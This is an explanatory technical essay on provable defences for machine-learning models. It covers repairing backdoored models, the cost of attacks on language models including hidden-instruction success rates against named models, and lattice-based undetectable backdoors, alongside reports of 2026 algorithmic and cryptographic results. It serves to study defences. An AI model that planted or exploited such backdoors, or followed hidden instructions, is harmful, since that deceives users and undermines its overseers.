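The repair loses precision. The proof guarantees an answer within δ of the true function only if the model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of input numbers. With 100 input numbers, the model has to be 2,000 times more precise than the repaired answer. The attacker can still move the answer anywhere within the margin δ. If a bank approves every loan whose score exceeds a cut-off, an applicant just below it might still benefit from the backdoor.

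Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues remove this systematic bias in a second version, which compares the model with some correctly labelled examples. This version requires that no adversary controls the noise in the true labels.

### Which tasks qualify

The same approach works for polynomials of degree d, with d + 1 points on each line instead of two. The loss of precision grows quickly, to a factor of up to about (nd²)ᵈ, ignoring constants. With n = 100 input numbers and degree 3, this factor is more than 700 million.

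Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In 100 dimensions, the polynomial (1 − |x|²)², where |x| is the distance from the centre of a ball of radius 1, equals 1 at the centre but is below 0.01 on more than 99% of the ball. A model that always answers 0 is therefore close to correct on almost all of the ball whether the true function is this polynomial or the constant 0, so a defender who sees only the model can't tell whether the true answer at the centre is 0 or 1.

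The third class consists of functions of n bits. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether some set of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. The method applies if every parity in the sum has a weight of at least some threshold τ. This covers functions that depend on only a few bits, and shallow decision trees. Here the defender produces an entire clean model in two steps:

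1. Query the untrusted model to find which parities have large weights, using an algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin.
2. Estimate each of those weights from correctly labelled random examples, without using the untrusted model.

If the model is accurate enough, the first step gives the same list of parities whatever the attacker did, so the clean model is practically independent of the backdoor. For trees of depth 10 on 1,024 bits, the standard way to learn from random examples takes about 1,024¹⁰, or 10³⁰, steps, while the repair takes polynomial time. An untrusted model is therefore useful, because the defender can query it on chosen inputs instead of relying on random examples. But the repair requires a model that is wrong on at most about one input in 38 million, an accuracy few trained models could reach.

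The conditions apply to the task, so a neural network of any design qualifies if the right answers to its task are close to one of these functions and the inputs are uniformly distributed. Image recognition and conversation aren't known to meet either condition. To correct the label of one photograph, the defender would need a rule for computing it from the labels of random, unrelated photographs, and nobody knows such a rule.

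For some tasks no such rule can exist. If the right answers have no structure, knowing them for other inputs reveals nothing about the right answer for x*. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that repairing a model for such a task requires about as many labelled examples as training a new one. A theorem by Vitaly Feldman also implies that no method can beat training from scratch if it must work for every distribution of inputs. Any extension to ordinary neural networks must therefore use some special structure in their tasks or in their weights, which these methods never inspect.

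## Whether the hard problems stay hard

Most of the guarantees described so far depend on some problem being hard, though repairing a model's answers with random queries does not. Those that do hold only if the best possible attack needs more computation than the attacker has. In late 2026, AI systems found faster algorithms for several problems that experts had believed to be hard.

### From a growth rate to a budget

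Most of the proofs above give asymptotic security, which describes how fast an attacker's chance of success shrinks as keys get longer but guarantees nothing about a key of any particular length. For example, an attack that takes 2^(n/10) steps on an n-bit key takes exponential time, yet it breaks a 128-bit key in about 7,000 steps.

A concrete guarantee specifies the attacker's number of steps, the number of queries to the system and the chance of success. One such guarantee is that an attacker who takes 2⁸⁰ steps and sees a million signatures has at most a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of forging another. If a processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second rents for $2 an hour, and each step is one operation, that attack would cost about $670,000.

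| Steps in the attack | Cost |
|---|---|
| 2⁶⁴ | $10 |
| 2⁸⁰ | $670,000 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | $700 billion |
| 2¹²⁸ | $2 × 10²⁰ |

The last figure is more than a million years of the world's economic output.

Cryptographers choose a key length at which the fastest known attack would need, say, 2¹²⁸ steps. This leaves a margin for cheaper computers. If an attacker can afford 2⁸⁰ steps today and computing power per dollar doubles every year, the same budget will not buy 2¹²⁸ steps for another 48 years.

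If attacks improve, users may need a larger security margin. The US National Security Agency (NSA) tells operators of its most sensitive networks to use the largest versions of two new algorithms, which are designed to take 2²⁵⁶ steps to break, as the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) explains in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. If someone found an attack that halved the exponent, breaking them would still take 2¹²⁸ steps. The larger margin adds little to the user's work, even though each extra bit of security doubles the attacker's.

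### A budget for attacks on a model

A developer could make the same kind of statement about a model, giving the attacker's access, number of attempts and chance of success. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the strongest attacker made up to 320 attempts per scenario and succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 34 of 100 scenarios, or fewer than 950 attempts per success. If each attempt took 10¹⁶ operations, a success would cost about $5 at the rate above. A commercial service would charge more, but many attackers could afford even a thousand times that price.

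This figure and a cryptographer's estimate both come from the best attack anyone has tried, so a cleverer attacker could lower either. The cryptographer's estimate is more trustworthy because many systems rely on the same few hard problems, and each failed attempt to solve one is evidence that every system using it is secure. Researchers haven't agreed on a hard problem that an attacker on a language model must solve, so each new model needs fresh testing.

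Models also have no equivalent of a longer cryptographic key. Giving QwQ-32B 160 times as much reasoning reduced its failures against hidden instructions by a factor of only 2.6, and the general theorem for classifiers guarantees at most a quadratic gap between the attacker's and defender's budgets. Developers have the most control over the attacker's query budget, because they can count attempts and block suspicious accounts when they host the model themselves, but they lose that control if they publish the weights.

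### Two hypotheses about polynomial gaps

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm could bring the exponent below 2. A similar hypothesis gave an exponent of 3 for all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the distance between every two points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both with algorithms that take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened. Claude also verified the main results with the proof checker Lean.

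Earlier researchers had shown that a fast method for finding certain triangles in networks would speed up both problems. They took this as evidence that finding the triangles was hard. The triangle problem amounts to computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. The new algorithm adapts a recursive multiplication method from 1982 and skips every branch that does not contribute to a selected entry. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities without success. The decades without progress had shown only that human researchers had not found a fast method.

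The new 3SUM algorithm saves very little in practice. Ignoring constants, it is faster than the textbook algorithm by a factor of n^0.0008. At n = 10⁹ this is 1.017, which saves about 1.6% of the steps. The number of steps would halve only at n = 2¹²⁵⁰, or about 10³⁷⁶. The new algorithm's constants are also "enormous", so the textbook algorithm is probably still faster at any realistic size.

A guarantee that depends on a polynomial gap loses more than 1.6%, because nobody now has a good reason to think that the exponent will stay near 2. Suppose a defender uses 3SUM as a puzzle that takes 10⁹ steps to set and takes the attacker 10¹⁸ steps to solve. The attack takes only about 17 minutes on one of the processors above, so the margin is already thin. If the exponent fell to 1.5, the attacker would need about 3 × 10¹³ steps, and the defender would have to do a thousand times more work to restore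 the original difficulty. By contrast, when an attack takes exponential time, the defender can make up for a halved exponent by doubling the key length.

The theorem of Gluch and colleagues about classifiers doesn't assume that any problem is hard, so no new algorithm can refute its quadratic gap.

### A hypothesis about exponential time

Alman and Vassilevska Williams thought that refuting a third hypothesis, about logical formulas, might need other techniques. It fell within the month. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a formula built from clauses of three variables. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. As *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains on the blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI refuted it with an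 algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, in proportion to

n log log n / √(log n).

This also refuted the stronger version that Alman and Vassilevska Williams had discussed. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm does no better than trying every possibility until a formula has 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. A refutation can therefore hold asymptotically and have no effect on any formula that a computer could store.

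OpenAI's algorithm narrows one assumption behind signed inputs. To keep signatures short, Garg and colleagues assumed one-way functions that take exponential time to invert. Inverting a function amounts to satisfying a logical formula with about one variable for each gate in the circuit that computes the function. If the number of gates is proportional to the input length n, the algorithm inverts the function in less than exponential time, so the function doesn't meet the assumption. If there are about n² gates, the algorithm's bound is worse than trying all 2ⁿ inputs, so it doesn't rule out the assumption for functions of that size.

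### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them. The companies said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

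The statement omits which algorithms are affected, how much easier an attack has become, and the methods. Valsorda inferred from the wording of the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many websites use for signatures and key exchange, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Neither company has confirmed this.

The standards agency NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organizations to adopt them faster. The advice surprised the security expert Bruce Schneier, who notes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. Researchers have therefore had less time to attack them.

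A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a separate attack on some of the lattice problems behind these standards. It needs a quantum computer and works on structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes cryptography faster. For a fixed number of components, each of size n, its running time is n^(O(log n)), far below exponential. But the standards keep n small. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists sizes of 256, 512 and 1,024, and advises existing users of the standards to change nothing for now, because a hurried switch could introduce worse mistakes.

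In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest keys in two of the standards, so older attacks still require much less computation. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but whether they will threaten real key sizes is unknown.

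The binary codes of Lu, Silbak and Wichs can be based on ordinary LWE, which corresponds to lattices without the special structure. Anthropic reported no better attack, classical or quantum, on mainstream systems of that kind, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them.

None of these discoveries shows that one-way functions don't exist. That would require a way to invert every easily computed function on at least a noticeable share of its outputs. A weakness in one family of functions doesn't make the others easy to invert, and the new algorithm for 3-SAT is far from polynomial time. The existence of one-way functions is still neither proved nor refuted, so the theorem that ties better codes to them is unaffected. But a designer has to pick a particular function, and that function can turn out to be easy to invert.

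### What a code keeps when its assumption fails

If the attacker can find hash collisions or forge signatures, the receiver's list still contains the true message, but the receiver can no longer reject false candidates. A receiver who learns of the failure can go back to unique decoding of the same codewords, which still corrects as many errors as Hamming's limits allow. At a rate of 0.7, for example, the hash-folding code would then correct errors in 15% of the symbols instead of 30%. The codes lose almost nothing against natural noise, because random errors hardly ever produce a hash collision or a valid signature.

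A designer can also prepare for a failure by using two hash functions from unrelated families. The sender puts both hashes in the control symbols, and a false message has to match both, so the code stays secure as long as finding collisions remains infeasible for at least one of the functions. In the earlier example with 1,000 symbols, a second hash with its own seed adds 512 bits. The control code then corrects 448 symbol errors instead of 474, still well above the 300 the designer needs. CIRG recommends the same approach for encryption and signatures, combining schemes based on different mathematics.

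Replacing a broken hash function means updating the encoders and decoders. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) calls the ability to switch algorithms, rather than faith in any one of them, the real measure of readiness. Switching takes time even when a replacement is ready. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their systems to the post-quantum standards several years from now, but after their discoveries they brought the date forward to the first half of 2027.

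If a hard problem turns out to be easy, an attacker still can't corrupt a message that the receiver has already decoded. Encrypted messages are more exposed, because adversaries are already collecting them to decrypt later, according to the NSA release that Schneier quotes. Archives are exposed too, so their owners have to re-encode them before an attacker can exploit the weakness.

### What a model keeps

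If the signature scheme fails, signed images have no protection until the source switches to another scheme. Switching doesn't require retraining the classifier, but cameras with the old scheme built into their hardware may need replacing.

An ordinary model has no part like a hash function that the developer can replace. When attackers find a method that needs less computation, the developer has to retrain the model or add new checks, without knowing in advance whether either will work. Running two learned defences together doesn't give the assurance that combining two hash functions does, because nobody has proved that fooling both defences is as hard as fooling the stronger one. Protections that never relied on a difficult search still work. Randomized smoothing covers small changes to the input, and a program outside the model can block forbidden actions.

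With backdoors, the failure of a hardness assumption can help the defender. An auditor who could solve the lattice problem behind Goldwasser and colleagues' cosine networks could tell a tampered network from an untampered one. But the newer backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues would become more dangerous if its lattice problem could be solved. Auditors still couldn't detect it, and anyone who could solve the problem, not just the person who planted the backdoor, could find pairs of inputs that the network confuses.
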